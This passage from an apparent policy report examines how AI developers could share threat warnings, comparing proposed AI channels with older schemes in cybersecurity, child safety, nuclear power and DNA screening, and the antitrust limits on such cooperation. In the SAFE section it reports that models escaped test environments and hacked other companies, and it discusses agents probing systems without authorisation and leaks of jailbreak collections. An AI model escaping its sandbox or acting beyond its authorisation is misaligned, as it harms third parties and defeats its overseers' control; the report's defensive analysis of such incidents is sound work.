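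In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) argued against creating entirely new channels because he thinks building on trusted relationships will be faster. He has a stake in the question as the Forum's director, but the Forum's history supports him on speed, since its legal groundwork alone took a year with only a few companies. Developers may also speak less freely when government agencies are listening. But the Forum's channel can't supply government intelligence. A new ISAC could take over the Forum's agreement for exchanges among developers and add a separate link to the agencies. A US government group announced in July 2026 partly fills this role by bringing developers together with providers of essential services, though Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its subject as software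 vulnerabilities.

The third design, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would collect reports of mishaps involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed it in August 2026. During earlier security tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. One of the victims, Hugging Face, helped draft the proposal, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

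Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the draft rules. Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects it has no authorisation. This would apply even if the AI had treated its surroundings as a simulation. Members would also have to report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts and the agent's actions and permissions. A first confidential report would be due within four business days, a preliminary public one within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

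The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which collects reports of mistakes so that the industry can learn from them. Reports of near misses may be the most valuable. Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist, who points out that nobody publishes cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through. Other companies running similar agents could learn from these cases before an agent succeeds.

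| | Forum's channel | AI ISAC (Banerjee and Aarne) | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Agreement since March 2025 | Proposal | Draft from August 2026 |
| Members | Six large companies | Developers, cloud operators and US agencies | Developers, users of AI, cloud and tool providers, researchers and others |
| Main subject | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Attacks on AI companies | Mishaps by AI agents |
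| Speed | No published deadline | Real-time government alerts | Four business days for a first report |
| Government's role | Not a member | Member | Observer |

SAFE combines two of the activities that the Forum separates. It has the definitions and deadlines of incident reporting, but companies would send their reports to an independent industry body. The draft offers no legal protection to a member whose disclosure later supports a lawsuit. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the proposal had met very little resistance, but OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, don't belong to the alliance.

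SAFE would do little against the phishing group, because four business days is too long to wait for account data and the group's members are people, not runaway agents. The Forum's channel or an ISAC would suit that case better. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's server would learn more from SAFE. The designs can therefore coexist, provided a company doesn't have to write up the same incident in three formats.

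### Members who take and do not give

Members of a sharing channel have an incentive to free-ride, because sending a good warning takes far more effort than receiving one. Gekker and colleagues suggest the usual remedies of membership fees, expected contributions, and benefits that depend on reporting.

A simple quota would encourage members to send worthless indicators. Meserole wants channels to favour meaningful warnings over volume. In the example of Alder and Birch, each reply records whether a warning led to a confirmed match. Those records make it possible to credit members for useful warnings and mark them down for misleading ones. A small company sees fewer attacks than OpenAI does, so contributions should be judged relative to company size.

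Expelling a member that contributes nothing harms the other members, because attackers could then use that company's models with less risk of being recognized. It would be better to keep sending the company basic account warnings but withhold the most valuable material, such as new jailbreak research and detailed analysis.

### Leaks of dangerous detail

A collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers as much as it helps defenders test their models. Even a list of network addresses would show a criminal which of his connections the companies have recognised. Gekker and colleagues therefore treat the channel as a valuable target that needs strong security. The Forum also plans to develop and share tools and resources that it considers too sensitive for public release.

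The risk of a leak grows with membership. Suppose 20 people at each of six companies can open the jailbreak collection, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, carelessly or deliberately. The chance of at least one leak is then about 11% a year, and it rises to about 41% with 26 companies. The channel's organizers can limit this risk by giving many companies access to the account warnings but very few people access to the jailbreaks. A description of the weakness is enough for many purposes, so the sender can withhold the working prompt until a recipient shows that it needs the prompt for testing.

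### Companies outside the channel

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the largest US developer outside the six-member Forum. A group that Anthropic or OpenAI has banned can switch to SpaceXAI's Grok models, and US agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies have copied. So SpaceXAI has information to share and could use the other developers' warnings. Banerjee and Aarne include it in their proposed ISAC. The Forum's planned trial with non-members could include it sooner, without requiring it to join the Forum or pay for three years of membership first.

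A start-up with one security employee can't review 1,045 matches, and may ban them all or ignore them. It needs a few warnings that have already been checked, preferably through software that applies both tests automatically. The larger members would bear most of the cost, but they would also benefit, since a blocked attacker may try the start-up next.

Independent researchers also find flaws, and often have no way to report them to more than one developer. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, an open-source system that sends a single report to everyone who needs it. At its release in July, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

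The Chinese developers are harder to fit into the channel. No US company will send Moonshot AI the indicators it uses to catch Moonshot's alleged copying. Yet a jailbreak that gets biological weapons advice out of Claude may also work on Moonshot's Kimi models, and a warning about it could protect people in both countries. Sharing it would require a separate, much narrower arrangement, because Moonshot could use the warning to get past Claude's safeguards until Anthropic repaired them.

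### Innocent users banned everywhere at once

A customer whom one company bans by mistake can normally use another company's service, but a sharing channel may take that option away. Suppose one member shares a list of 1,000 banned accounts, 2% of which belong to honest people, and those 20 people also use the services of five other members. If the five automatically ban every match, all 20 people will have lost access to all six services.

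Human review prevents most but not all of this. If each of the five companies independently catches 90% of Alder's mistakes, hardly anyone will lose all six services. But each of the 20 has a 41% chance of losing at least one more, so about eight of them will. The true number would probably be higher, because reviewers who all rely on Alder's evidence will tend to repeat its mistakes.

A mistaken accusation can also seem to be confirmed when it has only been repeated. If Birch bans a customer because of Alder's warning and then reports the ban, a third company may count two independent accusations where there is only one. Every warning should therefore include who first made the accusation and on what evidence, and a company that has only acted on another's warning should say so.

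Some honest customers are more likely than others to look guilty. The Frontier Model Forum's February brief on distillation acknowledges that every copying method it describes also has harmless uses. A university group that uses a model to grade 20,000 exam answers sends much the same traffic as a company training a rival model. People who share a network with criminals, or who unknowingly bought access from an unauthorised reseller, can also match several indicators at once.

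These customers need a way to appeal, but the channel's secrecy makes this difficult. Birch may be unable to tell the university group what Alder reported, and Alder has no reason to answer someone else's customer. The channel's operator could pass the appeal to Alder, set a deadline for its answer, and send any correction to every company that received the warning. The Forum's progress update and May brief discuss intellectual property and antitrust compliance, but neither mentions an appeal route or how long members keep personal data.

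Companies can also use milder measures than a ban. While a reviewer looks at the case, Birch could cap the university group's daily traffic or ask the group to verify its identity. Either step would slow a copier down and still let the group go on grading.

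## Judging a sharing scheme by the record of older ones

The Frontier Model Forum has published too little about its information-sharing channel for outsiders to judge it by results. Companies in other industries have exchanged warnings, or inspected one another's precautions, for much longer. Their experience suggests what makes such a scheme last and shows how easily the published figures can mislead.

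### A government exchange that relied on one contributor

In 2016 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which companies and public bodies exchange threat indicators in real time. It operates under the 2015 Act, which gives companies some legal protection when they share. Computers can read the indicators directly, so a bank could block a network address minutes after an electricity company reported it.

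The Act also required inspectors general to review the sharing every two years. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
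| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Sharing through CISA's program fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Most of the fall came from one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators and stopped because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The recovery in 2024 also came mainly from one contributor. A cybersecurity platform that joined in March supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% in the one for federal agencies. It added more than 4 million indicators to each collection, so the total may count many of them twice.

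Falling participation was an earlier sign of decline than falling volume. By 2021, half of the participants had left, but the number of indicators had dropped by only 18%. DHS OIG criticises CISA for doing too little to recruit new participants, but the indicators may also have been of limited use. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found little improvement in their quality even while volume and membership were growing. When the inspectors later surveyed 135 participants, only 10 replied. Those 10 found the service useful, but companies that ignored AIS had little reason to respond.

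AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. If the cost was the same in both years, each indicator cost about $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. The drop mostly reflects one new contributor and doesn't show that anyone prevented more attacks.

More of the warnings in an AI channel should be relevant to its members than in AIS. AIS connects organisations with little in common, whereas a phishing group that Anthropic bans may well try OpenAI next. But the AI channel would have six members instead of 304, so losing a large contributor would do even more damage.

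The financial sector's ISAC, FS-ISAC, is closer to an AI channel because its members face many of the same criminals. The non-profit, founded in 1999, admits only financial firms, charges them fees according to their size and lets them report anonymously. Members have kept paying for more than 25 years, which suggests that they value the service, although some may belong partly because US bank regulators recommended in 2014 that institutions of all sizes take part. Banks also have to verify their customers and report suspicious payments by law, so they have trained investigators who can use a warning, while a small AI company may have none.

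### Platforms that share signals about abuse

A man who befriends children in an online game may move the conversation to a messaging app and collect payments through a third company. Each company sees only part of what he does, much as each AI developer sees only part of a task split among several developers.

Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched in 2023, lets companies share "signals" such as account details, web addresses and hashes of images. Under the rules in the coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, an applicant must show that it has trained staff who can investigate. Members review each signal by hand before uploading it, and a member that receives one must do its own investigation before acting. Lantern does not support automatic bans.

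In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was trading abuse material. The payments company Block used them to find 18 connected Cash App accounts, which it closed and reported. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments from its own records. Microsoft found several Xbox accounts, and the police made arrests.

Lantern's totals are harder to interpret. The number of companies that contributed regularly rose from 12 in 2024 to 23 in 2025. But members took action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025, down from 102,082 in Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, and the number of web addresses they blocked or removed fell by 80%.

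The Tech Coalition cautions that members report results voluntarily and keep changing how they count. Missing reports are unlikely to explain the whole fall, since 21 companies shared outcomes in 2025, up from nine in 2024. A change in how one large member counts might explain it. Some signals also reached companies that had already dealt with the activity. Of the nearly 984,000 signals members shared in 2025, only 0.7% contained account information. An outsider can't tell from these figures whether Lantern became less effective.

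A signal can be useful even if it arrives after a company has acted. Roblox and Discord found that some of Meta's signals matched accounts they had already removed, which gave them more confidence in those decisions. Lantern now plans to count such matches. An AI channel should also count them, but separately from new discoveries.

Lantern publishes no figure for wrongful bans. Before Lantern launched, the consultancy BSR assessed its risks to human rights and warned that signals lose context when they move between platforms, and that a mistake does more harm when several companies act on it. BSR also suggested that the Tech Coalition look into outside audits and access for researchers. Members withdrew 44,210 signals in 2025, but the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each, so nobody can tell from its records how many were wrong and how many had expired.

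The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a similar scheme for terrorist material. By the end of 2024 its database held hashes of 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT (2025). It also has an emergency procedure for attacks with an online element, such as a shooting that the gunman livestreams. Members used the procedure seven times in 2024. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports 14 uses in 2025. The increase may reflect more attacks or the revised procedure that GIFCT introduced that year, so it isn't evidence that protection got better or worse.

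Platforms disagree far more about what counts as terrorist material than about what counts as child abuse material, so the entries in GIFCT's database need more checking. Outside researchers recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

AI developers face a harder problem than either scheme does. A hash of a known video will match identical copies wherever people post them, but a hash of a known prompt won't match a reworded version. A hacking request may also be legitimate, whereas an abuse image is illegal whoever holds it.

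### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, US nuclear companies realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plant and tells the company's chief executive the result, but doesn't publish it. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

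INPO's inspectors recognised the problem at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but they got results only after the government's regulator acted. They criticised the plant for years, and the owner did little. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company to replace its leaders, and it did.

US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000, so the plants became better run. INPO's share of the improvement is uncertain, because the regulator also tightened its rules and owners had their own reasons to sell more electricity.

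Insurers don't always make an industry safer. Trout collects cases in which they enforced safety codes and audited their clients, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or rewarded box-ticking. The nuclear insurer had an advantage because somebody else was already inspecting the plants closely.

AI developers would find it harder to let other companies inspect them. Most nuclear companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another company was no commercial threat. A visitor from OpenAI might learn things at Anthropic that are worth a lot of money. If inspections took place every two years, several generations of models would also come and go between them.

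### Voluntary screening by DNA suppliers

The makers of synthetic DNA have the most in common with AI developers. Laboratories send them genetic sequences, and they make and ship the DNA. Nearly all customers are honest, but a few might want to build a biological weapon, so careful suppliers check who the buyer is and use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. A customer whom one supplier refuses can still try another.

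The DNA synthesis industry's first attempts to organise screening went badly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a consortium that seven companies formed in 2006, shortly after a journalist showed he could order a fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed an automated check that would be faster and cheaper than the human review other firms favoured. Critics thought it would catch less, and its backers withdrew it within months.

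That November the same two suppliers and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose rules require an expert to review any worrying match. Competition could have lowered the standard for everyone, but the companies agreed on one close to what many of them already did.

IGSC members hold an estimated 80% of the world market, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*), so rivalry with China hasn't prevented a common standard. But there are more than 700 known suppliers, and *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. An attacker can look for the supplier that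 checks least, so the members' share of honest customers' orders doesn't measure how hard it is to avoid screening.

Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In an outside test that Epstein and colleagues discuss, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 IGSC members, filled the testers' orders. The consortium disputed the test. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, a supplier calls the consortium useful but "largely an honor system".

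Screening software does much better in laboratory tests. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blind trial by the US standards institute, NIST, in which every tool detected more than 95% of the dangerous sequences. But the trial covered only baseline screening, and an attacker will try to disguise the order. A supplier with good software can also still trust the wrong customer. Anyone judging an AI scheme should therefore test whole companies with unexpected requests.

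*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Honest customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily, and an attacker shouldn't be able to find out which suppliers are careless.

If the suppliers reach the 90% target and their mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries five of them at random still has a 41% chance that at least one fails to recognise his order. At 95%, the chance is 23%. A quick warning to the others from the first supplier that refuses him could stop him sooner than reaching either rate. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at other suppliers, but the consortium's rules mainly concern what each company does alone.

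Voluntary screening has also become harder to afford. The price of DNA has fallen while expert review is still expensive, so a supplier that skips screening can undercut the others. Many suppliers now want the law to require it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined them in an open letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

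On 5 November 2026, almost 17 years after the consortium's founding, the White House issued a policy with outside testing and penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. NIST will test both the suppliers and their software, and researchers who violate the policy can lose up to five years of federal funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover private customers.

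DNA suppliers have some advantages over AI developers. They ship a physical product, so they can take a day to check an order, while a chatbot's user expects an answer in seconds. The nearest equivalent of an open-weight model is a benchtop machine that prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Under the new policy, such a machine must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorised. Developers can't enforce a similar rule on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

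### A repair before the announcement

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether AI could redesign a known toxin so that screening software would no longer recognise it. They worked only on computers and sent their designs to four DNA companies for testing. Nearly all the designs passed, according to The Tech (2025).

Publishing at once would have shown others how to get past the screening, so Horvitz and Wittmann first brought together DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists, who worked on a repair for ten months. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that suppliers around the world received it. The research appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The repaired software caught nearly all of the designs the researchers considered most dangerous, though GlobalSpec notes that it missed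 a few. Nobody made the proteins, so it's uncertain how many would have been harmful.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how a group decided whom to tell about its experiment. The group took its method from the teams that handle newly discovered software flaws. It reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew nearly enough to do harm, so telling that person added little risk. AI developers could use the same test to decide who may see a new jailbreak.

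This is the best evidence from any of these industries that competitors can repair a shared weakness quietly, but the conditions were favourable. Many suppliers use similar software, so one repair could help them all, and none of them lost customers by installing it. Microsoft doesn't say how many installed it. AI developers each build their own filters and would have to adapt a repair to each of them. They can update their own services quickly, and they would need to, because ten months is longer than AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind on hacking skill.

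### Why some schemes last

Companies' fear for their shared reputation helped to start both INPO and the DNA consortia. That fear gives companies a reason to join, but much less reason to keep paying for precautions that outsiders can't see. The 2006 DNA consortium had the same motive as its successor and still faded, probably because nobody had the job of running it.

A good operator needs paid staff, and members have to trust it with sensitive material. AIS lost its largest contributor over security concerns. Lantern's operator can limit who receives a signal, and when the suspected offender is a child, it arranges for the signal to go only to the company concerned.

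Contributors also need to get something back soon. When Meta shared a link to abuse material on the storage service MEGA, MEGA's staff closed four accounts, found others connected to them and sent new signals back through Lantern, which Meta could then use. A company that sends indicators to AIS and hears nothing may reasonably conclude that nobody uses them.

Outside pressure matters most when a member refuses to improve. INPO needed the regulator's help at Peach Bottom, and DNA suppliers are asking for a law because they can't discipline companies that never joined. Insurers can add pressure if they base premiums on real inspections.

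There are only a few cases here, and schemes that ended early leave little record, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The comparison is also unfair to AIS, which looks like the worst of these schemes partly because the law required inspectors to examine it, whereas the Tech Coalition and GIFCT choose which figures to publish. An AI scheme with good figures and no outside audit may be no better than AIS was in 2020.

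### What to ask of an AI scheme

An evaluator could begin with eight measures.

| Measure | What to ask for | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | Hours from detection to arrival at other members, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | Praising accurate warnings that arrive too late |
| Warnings acted on | Share that members checked, and share that led to action | Treating volume as success |
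| New discoveries | Matches the recipient had missed, separate from those it already knew | Crediting the scheme for members' own work |
| Wrongful bans | Share of bans that reviewers overturn, and days until every member corrects the error | Counting every ban as a success |
| Dependence | Share of useful warnings from the largest contributor | Missing the weakness that AIS had |
| Participation | Members that sent, checked or answered a warning this quarter | Counting members in name only |
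| Coverage | Share of AI use, and share of the most capable models, including open-weight ones | Ignoring where attackers can go |
| Surprise tests | Share of planted cases that members catch | Trusting members' own assurances |

Members can manipulate some of these figures. If the operator rewards members for having a high share of their warnings acted on, they will send only the obvious cases. Surprise tests are harder to manipulate. An auditor could open 50 accounts at one company and matching accounts at the other members, use them all as a phishing group would, and measure how long each member takes to find its accounts after the first company sends a warning. The accounts should do nothing harmful, and only a few senior people should know about the test.

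Appeals are a poor guide to wrongful bans because many innocent users never appeal. An independent review of a random sample of bans would be better. If 6 of 200 bans were wrong, the true rate is probably between 1% and 6%. For a scheme that led to 30,000 bans a year, that means roughly 300 to 1,900 innocent users. The estimate is rough, but Lantern and the Forum publish nothing comparable, and one person could review 200 cases in a few weeks.

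None of these measures shows how much harm the scheme prevents. To estimate that, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the warnings. When the operator introduces a new type of warning about low-risk abuse such as spam, it could send those warnings to only a randomly chosen half of the members for the first month. If those members find the abusive accounts much sooner than the others do, the warnings are helping. Deliberately delaying warnings about weapons or attacks on hospitals would be too dangerous.

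Publishing each company's results would show attackers which companies to target, which is why Joshua and colleagues want to keep attackers uncertain. Publishing only totals would protect careless members from criticism. Under INPO's compromise, the auditor grades each company and shows the grades to the chief executives and the insurer. An AI scheme could also show the grades to the regulator and publish the totals once a year.

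## Keeping cooperation between rivals within competition law

Alder and Birch, the two invented developers that exchanged warnings about a phishing group, compete for the same customers. US competition law, usually called antitrust law, restricts what competitors may agree on. It almost certainly allows Alder to send its warning. It might forbid the two companies from agreeing to keep a dangerous model off the market, even if they did so only to protect the public. Many other joint measures fall between these two cases, and a cautious company lawyer may block them only because nobody can tell her whether they are legal.

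### The rule against restraints of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Because it covers only agreements, Anthropic does not violate it by deciding alone to delay a model, even if OpenAI later does the same for its own reasons. If the two companies arrange the delay together, a court can examine their agreement.

Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as a better or cheaper product. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", without any weighing. Competitors who fix a price, for example, lose in court even if the price was fair. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, because holding back supply is another way to raise prices. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause in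 this category, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell their products.

He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college football in which the Supreme Court described limits on output as ordinarily illegal per se. The Court still weighed the restraint before striking it down, because teams can't play one another without some common rules. AI developers would find it harder to argue that they need common rules, since each can sell its models without any agreement.

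AI developers may not be able to defend an agreement between them on safety grounds. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgement that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety defence for frontier AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But he doubts that a company's chief lawyer would want to go through years of litigation to test this.

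The penalties encourage caution. US law triples the damages, so customers who prove that an illegal agreement cost them $100 million can collect $300 million. The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can also bring cases. For a company, a 1% chance of a $300 million judgment is an expected loss of $3 million, before legal fees. If joining a sharing scheme would save the company less than that, its lawyers have reason to advise against it, even if the scheme might save hospitals and banks far more.

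Under competition law, exchanging a threat indicator is much safer than exchanging a promise to delay a product. When Birch learns that a network address belongs to phishers, it can't use the address to raise its prices, and it still competes with Alder for every honest customer. The warning also improves both companies' products. A joint delay keeps a product from customers, and a court may refuse to count its main benefit, which goes to the general public.

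### Five actions in order of risk

Felstead's earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), lists the main forms that cooperation on safety could take, including sharing incidents, testing one another's models, setting technical standards and pausing development. The table applies the same principles to five examples. The ranking is a rough guide because no court has ruled on any of the five.

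| Action | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alder sends Birch hashed account details, and Birch decides for itself what to do | Low | Both companies still choose their own customers |
| Alder and Birch test each other's models for dangerous abilities | Low to moderate | Each may learn about the other's future products |
| Large developers agree on a minimum standard for biology filters | Moderate | The standard may shut out smaller rivals |
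| They agree to ban the same reseller | High | A joint refusal to deal with someone can be an illegal boycott |
| They agree to hold back new models for six months | Very high | The agreement limits output |

The details of an action can change its place in the table. Alder's warning becomes riskier if it includes what the banned customers were paying, or if Birch has promised in advance to ban everyone Alder names. A rule that each recipient must investigate and decide for itself therefore lowers the legal risk as well as protecting innocent users.

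OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already public. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have deterred them from testing unreleased ones. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain this limit equally well.

A common filter standard is fairly safe if any company can help write it and meet it in its own way. It would be much harder to defend if the only way to comply were to buy an expensive tool from one of the companies that wrote it.

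Felstead distinguishes three arrangements for pauses. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which tells them when to stop, they have a better defence than with a direct pact, but one company's failed test still reduces another company's output. A formal pact between the companies carries the most risk. Companies in Case B, where each gains by cheating, need terms that make a pause believable, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, but those terms are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

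### Guidance that the agencies gave and withdrew

Until recently, a company lawyer could look up how the federal agencies would judge a joint project. The DOJ and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. In April 2014, after hearing that some companies were afraid to share cybersecurity warnings with competitors because lawyers had advised against it, the agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust law shouldn't be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Congress wrote the same position into law 20 months later, in the 2015 Act.

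The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. Early in 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to replace the guidelines, and several organisations, including the research group RAND, asked for any new guidelines to cover cooperation on AI safety. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

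No new guidance on AI had followed by the summer, when Just Security published the Law Reform Institute's case for legislation, and none seems to have appeared since. Several antitrust experts were still asking for it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November.

A company can ask the DOJ for a "business review letter" or the FTC for an advisory opinion on a specific plan. The review often takes months, which is too slow for a warning about accounts, but it could work well for the rules of a sharing channel, which change rarely. Once the DOJ has reviewed the rules, members would not need to ask again about each warning.

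The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research projects by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason and limiting plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount. A joint laboratory for testing models might qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a joint delay. The Law Reform Institute says the Act suits formal contracts better than quick exchanges between researchers.

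### The 2015 Act and its repeated expiry

The 2015 Act protects companies from antitrust and other liability when they share cyber threat indicators with one another or with the government. A network address from which criminals attack a hospital is clearly such an indicator, but a pattern of prompts that suggests distillation may not be. The Act clearly does not cover an agreement to delay a model.

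Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to AI. The Law Reform Institute argues that it doesn't cover the current risks, while Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already protects exchanges of relevant research between developers. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add new ones for threats such as distillation.

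The Act's original term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

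On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would keep the Act in force until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Democrats will control the Senate next year, and Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal. That makes a longer extension look more likely than it did in the autumn.

The Act matters for AI even if it never mentions distillation. CNAS (2026) points out that the administration's plans for an AI ISAC and for warnings about AI vulnerabilities rely on sharing arrangements built on the Act's legal framework. Anyone designing an AI channel should plan for the Act to lapse again, for instance by having members agree beforehand which kinds of warning they will keep exchanging without its protection.

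### Whether the law or rivalry keeps companies apart

Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, has given the most specific evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation. He told Congress that the Forum's members had to take a "fairly conservative approach" even when discussing how to identify distillation. He said antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

His account fits the ranking of the five actions. Companies identify a copier by comparing evidence, which is fairly safe under competition law, but countering one might require them to agree on whom to ban or which models to hold back, which is not. His account also fits Bloomberg's April report on the Forum, which was about detecting copying.

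The Law Reform Institute reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that competition law discourages cooperation, and blame their companies' lawyers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have asked the government for years to clarify the law. Developers should know whether the law is an obstacle, but they would also benefit from an exemption. Companies also find it more comfortable to blame the law than to admit that they don't want to help a competitor.

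The lapses of the 2015 Act are a rough test of how much legal protection affects sharing. If legal fear were the main obstacle, companies would have shared much less when their protection expired or became uncertain. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His members already had contracts and habits of sharing, and they could reasonably expect Congress to renew the Act, perhaps retroactively. AI developers are more like the new organisations, so a lack of legal protection may discourage them more than it did his members.

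Legal protection alone isn't enough. Automated Indicator Sharing lost most of its participants while the 2015 Act was in force, so fear of antitrust law can't explain why they left.

Rivalry also explains some gaps in cooperation that the law doesn't. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement under existing law, and antitrust law doesn't prevent SpaceXAI from joining them. The Law Reform Institute considers fear of antitrust law a central factor, but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

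Rivalry and a shortage of staff probably hinder the exchange of account details at least as much as the law does, because the legal risk is already low. The law is a serious obstacle to a joint ban or a joint delay, even between companies that trust each other. A developer that blames the law for not sharing information could show that it is sincere by sending the DOJ a draft of the sharing rules it would like to adopt. Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports an exemption, similarly argues that companies would then lose their excuse for not sharing.

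### What the 2026 bill would allow

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105). Members of the House introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9914, on the same day. The bill would create two antitrust exemptions, one for exchanging information and assistance and one for jointly holding back AI. Both apply only to a list of "covered" risks:

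- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity under their control, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or switch it off.
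- AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve without human direction, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
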